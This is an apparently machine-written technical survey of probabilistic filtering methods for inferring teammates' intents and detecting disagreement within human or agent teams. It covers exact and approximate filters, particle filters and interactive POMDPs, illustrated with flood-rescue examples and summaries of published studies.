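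Kaminka and Tambe suggest using both rules. The team disagrees if even the explanation with the most agreement contains a disagreement, and it agrees if even the one with the least agreement contains none. Otherwise, the observer has to check, for example by asking. Checking was necessary in four of the eight cases. If the scout also monitors the team, it catches the two cases the attacker missed, because the scout, unlike an outside observer, knows its own plan and can see whether the attackers have landed.

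*Detecting Disagreements in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Teams* (Kaminka) describes YOYO, a method for larger teams. Its running time grows linearly with the number of agents, and Kaminka tested it on problems with thousands of agents. YOYO is guaranteed to report only real disagreements, but it may miss some.

A strong prior for agreement can make a probabilistic filter act as if it had chosen a single explanation, even though it can keep several. Suppose the firefighter walks steadily towards bridge 1 and the officer towards bridge 2, with fixed targets and the same step probabilities as before. The table shows how the starting probability that their targets differ affects the joint filter.

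| Starting probability of different targets | After one step each | After three steps each | Steps each until different targets are more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |

With a starting probability of zero, the filter treats every step in the wrong direction as a mistake, no matter how many there are. This matters in the phone call example because the rescuers may have misheard each other and set off for different bridges, a problem that a coach should catch.

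A low starting probability of misalignment prevents false alarms. If both rescuers are heading for bridge 1, their first steps still point towards different bridges with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. With a starting probability of 0.5, the observer would judge misalignment more likely than not in each of these cases. The best setting is the rate at which similar teams fail to agree. If no recordings are available to estimate that rate, the observer should at least keep the starting probability above zero.

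### Hearing what members tell each other

If the observer can hear the phone call, the agreement is no longer a hidden cause. What each rescuer says becomes part of the joint action, like Rob's visible step towards a box, so one filter per member is exact again as long as there is no other hidden link. If the firefighter says "bridge 1", the officer's filter can still keep some probability for bridge 2 in case the officer misheard.

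Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, analysed 29 teams of five people who communicated only by text chat. Each team had to use six clues to work out which of five suspects had committed an art theft. One clue went to every member, and each member also received a different one of the other five. Members had five minutes to share what they knew, and each could write only to certain teammates.

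Westby and Riedl simulated a program for each participant that saw the messages this person sent and received. It kept one distribution for the participant's own beliefs and a separate one for each teammate who could write to them. A teammate's distribution started out uniform and changed only when that teammate sent a message:

p_new(s) ∝ p_old(s) × p(message | s)^(−log p_old(s))

Here s is a suspect. Without the exponent, this would be Bayes' rule. The exponent is about 1.6 for a suspect with probability 0.2 and about 0.1 for one with probability 0.9, so a message has less effect on suspects who already seem likely. The program predicted the participant's answer by multiplying the distributions together, with an adjustable weight on the teammates' distributions.

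A program that used only the participant's clues gave the same answer as the participant 46.6 percent of the time. Adding the messages the participant sent raised this to 73.0 percent, which shows that the messages revealed much about what people believed. The version tuned for agreement, which also used teammates' messages, reached 79.7 percent. Westby and Riedl tuned the programs on data from the same experiment, so agreement with new participants could be lower.

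The study did not compare separate distributions with a joint one, and its programs had access to only part of the conversation. If one teammate repeats a clue that came from another, a program that did not have the original exchange may count the clue twice. An observer who read all the chats could trace the clue to a single source.

Westby and Riedl also simulated each program passing on one message to each neighbouring teammate. The program chose the message that would bring the teammate's estimated beliefs closest to the participant's. This raised the programs' own accuracy in naming the culprit from 77.2 to 82.1 percent, compared with 79.0 percent for randomly chosen messages. No participant saw these messages, so the result does not show that people would have done better with them.

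The researchers coded the messages by hand and left out ambiguous ones and those about coordinating the team. But for a rescue team, a coordination message such as "let's both take bridge 1" could be the most useful kind. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (Kim, Chacha and Shah, 2013) focuses on this kind of conversation. Its method infers a team's final plan from a processed form of their planning discussion, using a prior based on which plans are logically valid. It was 83 percent accurate on average.

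If the observer may have misunderstood the conversation, some of the dependence remains. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.83 to the rescuers having agreed on bridge 1 and 0.17 to bridge 2. A mistake about the agreement would affect its estimates for both rescuers. Separate filters would give a probability of 2 × 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.28 that the rescuers are heading for different bridges, even if they understood each other perfectly. The observer can avoid this error by treating the two interpretations as values of c and running a separate filter for each rescuer under each interpretation.

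## Approximating the joint distribution

Running a separate filter under each value of a shared cause works when the observer can list the possible causes and they stay fixed. This method fails when members keep influencing each other through a channel the observer cannot hear. Suppose ten rescuers discuss their targets over a private radio throughout the task, so that each one's next intent depends on the others' current intents. With five possible intents each, an exact filter has to store a probability for each of 9.8 million combinations and compute about 95 trillion terms per step for the full joint update, so the observer has to use an approximation.

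### Projecting after each exact update

Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, divide the hidden variables into groups and keep one small distribution per group. In a team, a group could be a single member or several who work closely together. Each time step has three parts:

1. Treat the groups as independent, and multiply their distributions to get a joint starting point.
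2. Update exactly for one step, using the transition rule with all its links between members and then the probability of the joint action.
3. Sum the result to get a new distribution for each group, and discard everything else.

The last part is a *projection*, which replaces the exact result of part 2 with the closest distribution in which the groups are independent.

In an invented example, two rescuers have a private radio and a choice of two bridges. Initially, the observer gives each bridge a probability of 0.5 for each rescuer, independently. The rescuers then talk. If they had the same target, each keeps it with probability 0.9. If their targets differed, each picks either bridge with probability 0.5. Both then step towards bridge 1. As before, each rescuer takes this step with probability 0.8 if their target is bridge 1 and 0.3 if it is bridge 2.

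| Firefighter's target | Officer's target | After the radio exchange | After both steps | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge 1 | Bridge 1 | 0.33 | 0.655 | 0.611 |
| Bridge 1 | Bridge 2 | 0.17 | 0.127 | 0.171 |
| Bridge 2 | Bridge 1 | 0.17 | 0.127 | 0.171 |
| Bridge 2 | Bridge 2 | 0.33 | 0.092 | 0.048 |

The projection leaves each rescuer's probability of heading for bridge 1 at the correct 0.78, but it raises the probability that they are heading for different bridges from 0.25 to 0.34. Separate filters that ignored the radio would be less accurate on both, giving 0.73 and 0.40.

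### Why the error stays bounded

The observer repeats the projection at every step, so the errors could pile up. Boyen and Koller prove that they do not, as long as the hidden states change randomly enough. They measure the error by *relative entropy*:

D(p‖q) = Σ_x p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p is the exact distribution and q the approximate one. The value is zero if they are the same, and large if q gives a low probability to something that is likely under p. In the radio example, the projection causes an error of 0.030.

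The *mixing rate* γ describes how quickly a transition rule makes the past irrelevant. For any two old mental states k_1 and k_2, some of the probability goes to the same new states whichever of the two was the true one. The mixing rate is the smallest such overlap for any pair:

γ = min over k_1, k_2 of Σ_j min[T(j | k_1), T(j | k_2)]

If the firefighter switches bridges with probability 0.1, an old target of bridge 1 leads to a new target of bridge 1 with probability 0.9 and bridge 2 with probability 0.1. These probabilities are reversed if the old target was bridge 2. The overlap γ is the sum of the smaller probability for each bridge, 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If the firefighter never switches, the two old targets always lead to different new ones, so γ = 0.

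Boyen and Koller's contraction theorem states that a transition reduces the relative entropy by at least the fraction γ:

D(p'‖q') ≤ (1 − γ) × D(p‖q)

Here p' and q' are the two distributions after the transition. The proof splits the transition into two stages. With probability γ, the new state comes from a distribution that is the same for p and q, so this part removes their differences. The rest cannot increase those differences.

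The theorem is easy to check for one rescuer. Suppose the exact probability of bridge 1 is 0.9 and the approximate probability is 0.5. The relative entropy is then 0.368.

| Chance of switching per step | Mixing rate | Largest error the theorem allows after one transition | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.361 | 0.351 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.147 | 0.052 |

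Seeing an action can increase the relative entropy in a particular case, but not on average. Suppose each projection adds at most ε. The newest projection then contributes up to ε, the one before it up to (1 − γ)ε, the one before that up to (1 − γ)²ε, and so on. However long the task lasts, the total cannot exceed

ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + ... = ε/γ

With γ = 0.2, the expected error is at most 5ε. If ε is 0.001, this bound is 0.005, and a standard inequality then limits the average error in the probability of any event, such as misalignment, to 0.05.

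The actual error is often much smaller than the bound. In the radio example, the mixing rate for the pair is also 0.2, so the next transition should reduce the error from 0.030 to at most 0.024, but the error actually falls to 0.0024.

With γ = 0 there is no bound, because the sum grows by up to ε at every step. This is a serious limitation for team tasks. The simulated flood rescuers normally keep their targets with probability 1, so the mixing rate is zero at most steps. The approximation may still work, since the members' actions can correct it, but the theorem gives no rate for this correction. In the phone call example, separate filters start with an error of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and use the observed actions to come close to the right answer after a few steps, although neither rescuer ever switches.

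The bound is also an average over the action sequences that the behaviour model would produce, so the error can be much larger after an unlikely sequence. A misunderstanding that a coach should catch may well produce such a sequence.

### What the bound implies for larger teams

Suppose each member independently switches bridges with probability 0.1. The mixing rate calculated from the transition rule for the whole team falls quickly as the team grows, from 0.2 for two members to 0.017 for six and 0.0018 for ten, so the bound rises from 5ε to about 58ε and 560ε. The worst case compares a team in which everyone wants bridge 1 with one in which everyone wants bridge 2. The two teams can end up in the same combination only if at least half the members of one of them switch at once.

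Boyen and Koller show that this calculation is too pessimistic when the approximate distribution treats the members as independent. The team's rate is then at least that of its slowest-mixing member, here 0.2, however many members the team has. The members don't have to be independent in the exact distribution. However, ε measures the error for the whole team, so it can still grow with the number of members.

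Links between members weaken the guarantee. If each member's new state depends on at most r members' old states, and each member's old state affects at most q members' new states, counting the member itself in both r and q, the rate is at least (γ/r)^q. Suppose γ is 0.2 and each rescuer listens to one teammate and is heard by one. Then r = q = 2, the rate is at least 0.01 and the bound is 100ε. If six rescuers all influence each other, the bound is about 700 million times ε, which is useless in practice.

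In experiments, the method did far better than these bounds suggest. Boyen and Koller tested it on a model for monitoring freeway traffic whose ten hidden variables form two loosely connected groups of five. Treating the groups as independent cut the time per update from 1.72 seconds to 0.11. The relative entropy averaged 0.0007 and did not grow over 1,000 steps, although the guaranteed rate was only 4 × 10^−8.

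The choice of groups greatly affected the error. Splitting the two groups into four smaller ones raised the average error from 0.0006 to 0.015 in a comparison over eight runs. Three groups that ignored the structure of the model gave 0.13. For a rescue team, this suggests putting people who talk to each other in the same group, even if that makes some groups larger.

### The factored frontier

The projection keeps the stored distributions small, but the exact update before it can still be too expensive. Murphy and Weiss (2001), in *The Factored Frontier Algorithm for Approximate Inference in DBNs*, avoid that update as well. Their *factored frontier* algorithm never forms the joint distribution. For each member, it does the following:

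1. It multiplies together the current distributions of only those members whose old states affect this member's new state.
2. It applies the transition rule and sums over the old states, which leaves a distribution over this member's new state.
3. It weights that distribution by the probability of this member's own action and normalises it.

In the radio example, the factored frontier gives each rescuer a probability of 0.73 for bridge 1, while the exact update gives 0.78. The exact update raises the firefighter's probability further because the officer has also stepped towards bridge 1 and the two have just talked. The factored frontier uses the officer's step only at the next transition, when the officer's new distribution becomes an input to the firefighter's.

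Suppose ten rescuers stand in a line and each talks only to the people on either side. The factored frontier computes about 10 × 5^4 = 6,250 terms per step, while an exact filter that updates one member at a time computes about 2.4 billion. For a line like this, the computation required by Boyen and Koller's method grows in the same way as that of the factored frontier. If the rescuers stand in a square grid instead, the computation required by Boyen and Koller's method grows exponentially with the side of the square.

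Murphy and Weiss also show how both methods relate to *belief propagation*, in which each variable in a network repeatedly sends its neighbours a message summarising the evidence it has received. The result is exact if the network has no loops. In a team, two members who influence each other create loops, so evidence about one can travel through the other and return as if it were new. Belief propagation on a network with loops is called *loopy belief propagation*. The factored frontier is equivalent to a single pass of loopy belief propagation, forwards and then backwards through time, and a live filter uses only the forward half. The version of Boyen and Koller's method with one variable per group is equivalent to a single pass on a modified network.

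More passes can therefore correct some of the errors. Murphy and Weiss tested this on a freeway traffic model trained on real data, with ten linked chains that each represented the traffic at one place. At first, the estimates swung back and forth between passes. Mixing 10 percent of each old message into the new one damped the swings, and after a few passes the results were more accurate than those of Boyen and Koller's method. In a model of a water treatment plant, two passes were enough.

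These tests used smoothing, which draws on the whole recording. A live coach using smoothing would have to go back over the earlier steps each time a new action arrived. The tests also showed that Boyen and Koller's method was slower than exact inference when there were fewer than 11 chains, because it does more work per chain.

### Particle filters

A *particle filter* represents the joint distribution by a random sample of complete hypotheses, called *particles*. For a team, each particle assigns a mental state to every member. The simplest version repeats four operations:

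1. For each particle, draw new mental states at random from the transition rule.
2. Give the particle a weight equal to the probability of the observed joint action under those mental states.
3. Divide the weights by their total. The probability of any event, such as two members heading for different bridges, is the total weight of the particles in which it is true.
4. *Resample* by drawing a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so that likely hypotheses get several copies and unlikely ones tend to disappear.

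A particle filter keeps the correlations between team members' mental states because each particle describes the whole team. Its error is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of particles. But Rebeschini and van Handel explain in *Can local particle filters beat the curse of dimensionality?* (2015) that the number of particles needed for a given accuracy typically grows exponentially with the number of hidden dimensions.

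Suppose the observer starts with 1,000 particles and no idea which of five intents each member has. With three members there are 125 combinations of intents, so about eight particles have the right combination. With six members there are 15,625, and the chance that even one particle has the right combination is about 6 percent. Some particles will have most members' intents right, but a few of these soon carry nearly all the weight.

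Rebeschini and van Handel demonstrate the problem with identical systems that do not interact. A joint particle filter can therefore fail on a team even when a separate small filter for each member would be exact. To address this, they divide the system into blocks and filter each block locally. If the correlations between distant parts are weak enough, the error bound does not depend on the size of the system. Like Boyen and Koller's projection, this method discards some correlations. Factored particle filtering also combines the two ideas, using samples to approximate the distribution of each group. *Exploiting Causality for Selective Belief Filtering in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2014) reviews it along with similar methods.

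A particle filter can lose rare hypotheses even when the team is small. Suppose two rescuers have agreed by phone on a bridge as their target, and the probability that they misheard each other is 0.01. With 100 particles, there is a 37 percent chance that none represents a misunderstanding. If none does and the targets never change, the estimated probability of a misunderstanding stays at zero whatever evidence arrives later. The observer can prevent this by drawing half the particles from the cases with a misunderstanding and giving them a total starting weight of 0.01. This is *importance sampling*, which allows any sampling distribution that covers every possible case, as long as the weights correct for the difference from the original distribution.

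### Sampling only some of the variables

If the distribution of the other hidden variables can be calculated exactly once a few are known, the observer can sample only those few and calculate the rest. *Rao-Blackwellised Particle Filtering for Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Doucet, de Freitas and colleagues, 2000) develops this technique, called *Rao-Blackwellisation*, into a general method.

It extends the separate filters for each possible agreement to teams that can change their agreement. Four options at each of 30 steps give 4^30 possible histories of agreements, so a Rao-Blackwellised filter samples them. Each particle contains one history and a separate filter for each member, and the observer updates it as follows:

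1. Draw the current agreement, given the particle's earlier ones.
2. Update each member's filter as if this agreement were the true one.
3. Multiply the particle's weight by the total of each member's filter before normalisation, which is the probability of that member's action.
4. Normalise the weights and resample, copying the filters along with each history.

For six members with five possible intents each, filtering with 500 particles requires about 500 × 150 = 75,000 terms per step. A joint filter over the intents and the four possible agreements requires 3.9 billion.

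Doucet and colleagues prove that sampling fewer variables never increases the variance of the weights. The reduction is largest when the variables calculated exactly would have varied a lot between samples. However, each particle takes longer to update, and how the observer samples the remaining variables still matters. If the observer draws the new agreement without looking at the latest actions, many particles will contain agreements that those actions contradict. Taking the actions into account gives the least variable weights but often requires too much computation. With only four possible agreements, the observer can do this by running each particle's filters for all four before choosing one.

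*Factored Probabilistic Belief Tracking* (Bonet and Geffner, 2016) gives a rule for deciding when sampling is necessary. A distribution splits exactly into smaller factors if, for every variable the factors share, the observer can work out its earlier value from its current value and the history. An agreement that never changes meets this condition, but the observer has to sample one that can change at random, because its earlier value can't be worked out this way.

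### Recognising plans at several levels

*Policy Recognition in the Abstract Hidden Markov Model* (Bui, Venkatesh and West, 2002) is the classic use of this method in plan recognition. It models one person whose intentions form a hierarchy. For example, someone who means to leave a building by the north exit must first leave the current wing, which requires going through a particular door. The policy at each level selects a policy at the level below, which runs until it succeeds or fails. The observer has only noisy measurements of the person's position.

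The number of combinations of policies grows exponentially with the number of levels, K. But if the observer knew every past position and when each policy had started and ended, the policies would form a chain in which each level is linked directly only to the levels next to it. Updating this chain takes very little computation because usually only the lowest levels change. Bui and colleagues therefore sample the positions and end times and calculate the probabilities of the policies exactly. The sampled part stays the same size however many levels there are.

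Bui and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary particle filter in a simulated building with eight rooms and three levels of policies. With N particles, the standard deviation of the estimated probabilities between runs was about 0.055/√N, compared with 0.26/√N for the ordinary filter. Each particle took about twice as long to update, but for the same computing time the variance was still about eight times lower.

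The advantage was about fivefold with real video from six cameras in a corridor, a laboratory and two offices. In one recording, a person stopped near a computer, and the system at first gave equal probabilities to using it and walking past, then settled on the correct answer as the person stayed there. Bui and colleagues describe only a few such examples, so the test shows that the method is efficient but not how often it recognises the right plan.

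Wang, Guralnik and Dixon (2025) also handle noisy positions this way in *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference*. They sample a moving agent's goal and planned arrival time, and track its position with a Kalman filter, the standard exact method for linear motion with Gaussian noise. In 100 simulated runs with 1,200 particles, the filter narrowed down the intent in 3.3 seconds on average, while the agents had at least 20 seconds to arrive. Apart from random disturbances, the agents moved as the filter assumed, and the method has not yet been extended to several agents.

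### BAIT: one filter for slow and fast changes

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian et al., 2026) uses particles at two levels to track the mental states of a driver who repeatedly meets the same self-driving car. The car tries to merge into the driver's lane, and the driver can yield or block it. One mental state is the driver's slowly changing belief about whether the car is assertive or defensive. The other is the driver's current strategy, which is how much weight they give to making progress and to avoiding a collision. The two are linked because a driver who believes that the car will give way tends to drive more aggressively. The driver and the car are closer to opponents than to a team, but a teammate's mental states could be linked in the same way.

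The filter has 20 particles for the belief, and each of these has its own 50 particles for the strategy. At each step, it does the following:

1. It moves each belief slightly at random, with a 2 percent chance of replacing it with a completely new value. This keeps alternatives available after resampling.
2. It moves each strategy towards the one that is typical for its belief and adds noise.
3. It reweights the strategies by the softmax probability of the driver's last five actions, with older actions counting for less.
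4. It reweights the beliefs by how well their strategies explain those actions. When the cars are close and the self-driving car is ahead, it also uses the gap between them and how fast it is closing.
5. It resamples each level separately, and only when too few particles carry most of the weight.

Both levels consist of samples, so the filter is not Rao-Blackwellised. It also departs from Bayes' rule because each action affects five successive updates.

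Mun and colleagues tested the filter in 600 encounters with simulated drivers whose strategies could change more abruptly than the filter assumed. The mean squared error for the belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.04 to 0.05, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2. They then had 30 people drive in a simulator, with 20 encounters for each of three versions of the car's controller. The errors were 0.02 to 0.05. Because these drivers' true beliefs were unknown, the researchers measured the errors against labels they had computed afterwards from the full recordings, using many of the same assumptions. The low errors therefore show that the live estimates agreed with estimates computed afterwards, but not that they were right about the drivers. The filter also predicted the movements of human drivers almost as well as those of simulated ones, which is a more independent check.

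The controller used these estimates to decide how to merge. When it was always predictable, drivers increasingly refused to yield. A version that switched between predictable and unpredictable behaviour made them yield about as much as one that was always unpredictable. Drivers gave the switching version a median trust rating of 3 out of 7, compared with 2 for the unpredictable version and 5 for the predictable one. The whole system took about 0.11 seconds per step in simulation. However, Mun and colleagues did not compare the two-level filter with an ordinary particle filter, so the study does not show how much the second level helps.

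### What each method loses

| Method | What it loses | When this matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Exact joint filter | Time and memory | Large teams |
| Boyen and Koller's projection | Correlations between groups, after every step | Intents that seldom change |
| Factored frontier | The same correlations, and some evidence from teammates' latest actions | Teams that coordinate just before they act |
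| Repeated loopy belief propagation | Time for extra passes, which may not settle on an answer | Live use in long tasks |
| Particle filter | Rare hypotheses | Large teams and unlikely misunderstandings |
| Rao-Blackwellised particle filter | Rare values of the sampled variables, and time per particle | Shared causes with many possible histories |

Losing correlations between players is often the most harmful approximation error for a coach looking for misalignment. In ToMCAT's task, for example, exactly one player has a different legend from the others, and a projection onto single players would discard this correlation at every step. Sampling preserves such correlations but needs enough particles to cover unlikely cases. An interactive particle filter needs even more, because its particles also describe what team members believe about each other.

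Developers can test an approximation meant for larger teams by running it and an exact joint filter on the same recordings of a small team and comparing the probabilities of misalignment.

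## Partial views and beliefs about teammates

The filters so far use a policy π_i(a_i | s, x_i), which assumes that each member sees the whole task state s when choosing an action. In the flood rescue, only the observer sees all of s. Each rescuer acts on what they have seen so far, which may be out of date. A different problem arises when the observer can't see part of the task state, as would happen with a robot working alongside the rescuers.

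### When members see less than the observer

Let o_i^t be what member i sees at step t. A rescuer with a good memory can use everything they have seen and done, so the general form of the policy is *history-dependent*:

π_i(a_i^t | o_i^0, a_i^0, o_i^1, a_i^1, ..., o_i^t, x_i^t)

Filtering with such a policy would not be much harder. An observer who sees the whole map can usually work out what each rescuer could see at every step, so the history is a known input, just as s was. Using one filter per member also remains exact, even if the rescuers sometimes misperceive things, as long as their errors are independent and each filter tracks its own member's errors.

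Learning the policy is the hard part. If a rescuer can have any of ten views at each step, there are 10^12 possible sequences of views after twelve steps, and a few hundred recordings contain almost none of them.

TIC, the coaching system that Seo and colleagues built for the flood task, therefore uses an approximation:

π_i(a_i | history, x_i) ≈ π_i(a_i | s, x_i)

It simplifies the transition rule in the same way. The observer can do this because it sees s, even though the rescuers don't. The policy's input is now one of about 16,000 task states, few enough for BTIL's tables, instead of one of endlessly many histories. The filter needs only its previous distribution and the latest step.

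The approximation fails when two people in the same situation know different things. Suppose a medic has joined the team and cleared the campsite, which the officer saw but the firefighter did not. Later, the officer and the firefighter are at the same crossroads, and both intend to go to bridge 1. The north road leads straight there. The east road is the usual way to bridge 2, but it also leads to bridge 1 by a detour past the campsite. The firefighter may take the detour to pick up people who, as far as the firefighter knows, are still waiting there, while the officer has no reason to.

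In an invented example, someone heading for bridge 1 takes the east road with probability 0.6 if they think the campsite is occupied and 0.1 if they know it is empty. Someone heading for bridge 2 takes it with probability 0.9 either way. If half the people in the recordings knew the campsite was empty, the learned policy gives a probability of 0.35 for bridge 1, the average of 0.6 and 0.1. The observer starts with a probability of 0.5 for each bridge and sees someone take the east road.

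| What the filter uses | East road if heading for bridge 1 | Resulting probability of bridge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average policy, for either rescuer | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Firefighter's own knowledge | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Officer's own knowledge | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The right answer would be 0.72 for an observer who had just arrived. TIC's observer watched the whole task and saw who was near the campsite, but its policy does not take that information into account. The error can also grow. If the firefighter comes to a second crossroads like this one and makes the same choice, the average policy raises the probability of bridge 2 to 0.87, while the correct figure is 0.69.

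Adding what each rescuer knows to the task state would fix this. With a yes-or-no record for each of the four sites, a rescuer's policy would have up to 16 times as many possible inputs, about 256,000, and learning it would require far more recordings. DTIL, the later method that uses each member's own view, doesn't assume that people have information they lack, but it relies on x_i to represent what they remember.

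Seo and colleagues' simulated rescuers did not behave as the approximation assumes. Each acted on a single best guess about the task state, which could be wrong, and did not react to teammates out of sight. TIC still estimated their intents much better than chance in all four test tasks, and Seo and colleagues conclude that the modelling assumptions do little harm given enough data. They did not compare TIC with a filter that was given each rescuer's guess, so it is unknown how much accuracy the approximation loses.

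### Estimating what a person has seen

In *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, Kolb and Feigh (2024) tested whether a program can work out what people know from what was in their view. Participants cooked soup with a robot in a version of Overcooked that showed them only a half-circle ahead of them. The program kept one map of the objects in the kitchen and another estimating the participant's own map. When an object came into the participant's view, the program copied it from the first map to the second. Every 30 seconds the game paused to show the participant two questions, such as where the nearest tomato was.

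When the whole kitchen was visible to the program, its answers matched those of the 30 participants 55 to 75 percent of the time on average. Kolb and Feigh found few moments when someone with perfect perception would have held a false belief that affected an answer. People had mostly seen the relevant changes but did not always remember them. A record of what was in view therefore gives an upper limit on what someone knows, and the model also needs a rule for forgetting.

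Kolb and Feigh then replayed the games with the program limited to what the robot could see. Agreement did not fall significantly, although both players always knew where the other was, which made the task easier. The program still made individual mistakes. In one game, the person put a plate on a counter behind the robot, but the robot's map still showed the plate in the person's hands, and so did its estimate of the person's map.

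A later version works in three dimensions. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, had a simulated robot follow a simulated person through a house in which most objects had moved. The robot estimated where the person thought each object was, with an average error of about 0.36 metres. But the person noticed everything in view and never forgot it, so the test did not include the problem found in the cooking study.

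### When the observer is a teammate

The robot made its mistake about the plate because it kept a single map. A filter would keep some probability for the plate being on the counter, but then it has to cover the task state as well as the mental state. Let i be the observing teammate, j the person it observes and o_i the observer's newest view. The update becomes

F(t, s', x') ∝ O_i(o_i | s', a) × Σ F(t−1, s, x) × π_j(a_j | s, x) × T_s(s' | s, a) × T_j(x' | x, s, a, s')

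O_i is the probability of the view. The sum runs over the old task state s, the old mental state x and the teammate's action a_j, which the observer may have missed. If the observer saw the action, the view includes that action and rules out all others.

The task's own rule T_s, which cancelled for an observer with a full view, stays here because s' is uncertain. For example, a robot that cannot see a bridge needs to know how often repairs succeed. The filter is also much larger. In the flood task, a firefighter estimating the officer's intent would need about 64,000 probabilities (16,000 × 4) instead of 4.

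With more than one teammate, uncertainty about the task state also links the observer's beliefs about their mental states. Suppose the firefighter cannot see bridge 1 and gives a probability of 0.5 that it has collapsed beyond repair. The officer and the medic are both near it, and each independently heads for it with probability 0.8 if it can be repaired and 0.1 if it cannot. The firefighter therefore gives each of them a probability of 0.45 of heading for the bridge. If the officer then radios "I'm going to bridge 1" and only the firefighter hears it, the firefighter can infer that the bridge is probably repairable, which raises the medic's probability to 0.72. An observer who could see the bridge would learn nothing about the medic from this message.

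An observer with a full view can see the condition of the bridge, but for the firefighter it is a hidden cause shared across teammates, so a separate filter for each teammate is no longer exact. One remedy is a Rao-Blackwellised particle filter that samples the unseen task states and actions. Each particle then contains a complete history, and given that history, one small filter per teammate is exact again.

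### BayesBeliefAgent

*BayesBeliefAgent*, from Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, takes a cheaper route. It is a language-model agent that cooks with an unfamiliar partner in an extended version of Overcooked. The hidden variable is the partner's current *skill*, ψ, a sub-task such as boiling rice or washing plates. The update is

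b_t(ψ) ∝ b_t'(ψ) × Π π_j(a_j | o_j, ψ)

The product runs over the partner's actions since step t', going back at most ten steps. The skill stays fixed within this window. When the partner visibly completes a skill, the agent starts a new window, in which each skill's prior is proportional to one plus the number of times the partner has completed it. For example, if there are ten possible skills and the partner has boiled rice three times and washed plates once, the prior is 4/14 = 0.29 for boiling rice and 1/14 = 0.07 for each skill the partner has not yet completed.

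The agent has neither the partner's view o_j nor the partner's policy π_j. It substitutes its own observations and its own low-level controller, the program that carries out a chosen skill:

π_j(a_j | o_j, ψ) ≈ π_i(a_j | τ_i, ψ)

Here τ_i is the agent's own history, so the agent in effect treats the partner as a copy of itself with the same information. This goes wrong if the agent can see a clean plate and the partner can't. A partner who goes to the sink to get a plate for the rice then looks to the agent like someone who has switched to washing up.

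BayesBeliefAgent also uses the estimate to decide when to drop its own current skill. Before each update, it multiplies the probabilities of the partner's recent actions under the skill estimated to be most likely. If the product is below 0.04, it prompts the language model for a new plan, provided that the estimate was stable, had a probability of at least 0.65 and had not triggered another change in the last few steps. The product shrinks as the window gets longer, so the threshold suits only predictable behaviour. For example, ten actions that each have a probability of 0.7 under the correct skill give a product of 0.028, which is below the threshold.

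Goel and colleagues tested it with 12 trained partners that preferred different kinds of work, in three kitchens. The comparison agent, ProAgent, also plans with a language model but does not interrupt a skill when its partner changes course. The table shows results for two of the kitchens. The "gap" is how often an agent with a correct estimate of its partner's skill still did something that did not complement that skill.

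| Kitchen | Agent | Correct skill estimates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | BayesBeliefAgent | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Open | ProAgent | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Ring | BayesBeliefAgent | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Ring | ProAgent | 0.71 | 0.38 |

The Bayesian estimates were hardly more accurate than ProAgent's, but BayesBeliefAgent did better because it acted on them in time. With partners who preferred plating and washing, it scored 1,533 in the open kitchen, against 732 for ProAgent. It interrupted itself about twice per game of 2,400 steps. Agents that replanned at fixed intervals, after certain events or when prompted by another language model scored about the same but replanned 43 to 169 times.

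In the third kitchen, where neither player can cook a meal alone, all the language-model agents scored close to zero. Agents trained specifically for the game did better than BayesBeliefAgent in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group. The study also provides little evidence about the substitute for the partner's view, because the agent could see the public state of the whole kitchen. The agent's partners were trained programs, so the study did not test the substitute for a human partner's habits.

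### Beliefs about beliefs

Modeling a teammate as a copy of oneself works poorly when the teammate is trying to predict what one will do. Suppose the firefighter is close to bridge 1 and the officer is close to bridge 2. They need to meet at one of the bridges but cannot see or hear each other. They will miss each other if each goes to the nearer bridge, or if each goes to the farther bridge because they expect the other to go to the nearer one.

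*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) represents this kind of reasoning with the *interactive POMDP*. In an ordinary POMDP, one agent keeps a probability distribution over the states of its environment. In an interactive POMDP, the distribution is over pairs (s, m_j), where s is a state of the environment and m_j is a model of the other agent. The model can be a simple rule, such as choosing actions at random, or it can describe a rational agent with its own beliefs b_j, possible actions, senses and goals.

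Two assumptions keep the agents separate:

- *Model non-manipulability* means that nobody's actions directly change another agent's model. The firefighter can change the officer's beliefs only by doing something that the officer can observe, such as lighting a flare.
- *Model non-observability* means that nobody sees another agent's model directly. The firefighter has to infer the officer's beliefs from what happens in the environment.

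After agent i acts and receives observation o_i, its new belief is

b_i'(s', m_j') ∝ Σ b_i(s, m_j) × p(a_j | m_j) × T_s(s' | s, a) × O_i(o_i | s', a) × O_j(o_j | s', a) × [b_j' follows from b_j, a_j and o_j]

The sum covers the old pairs (s, m_j), the other agent's possible actions a_j and its possible observations o_j. The square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. For the firefighter, the calculation works like this:

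1. Use each possible model of the officer to predict the officer's action.
2. Use that action and the firefighter's own to predict the new task state.
3. Weight the result by the probability of what the firefighter now sees.
4. For everything the officer might have seen, work out what the officer would now believe, and weight that belief by the probability of seeing it.

The fourth step replaces the learned transition rule T_j with a simulation. The officer's mental state changes because the officer is also updating probabilities, and the firefighter simulates that update.

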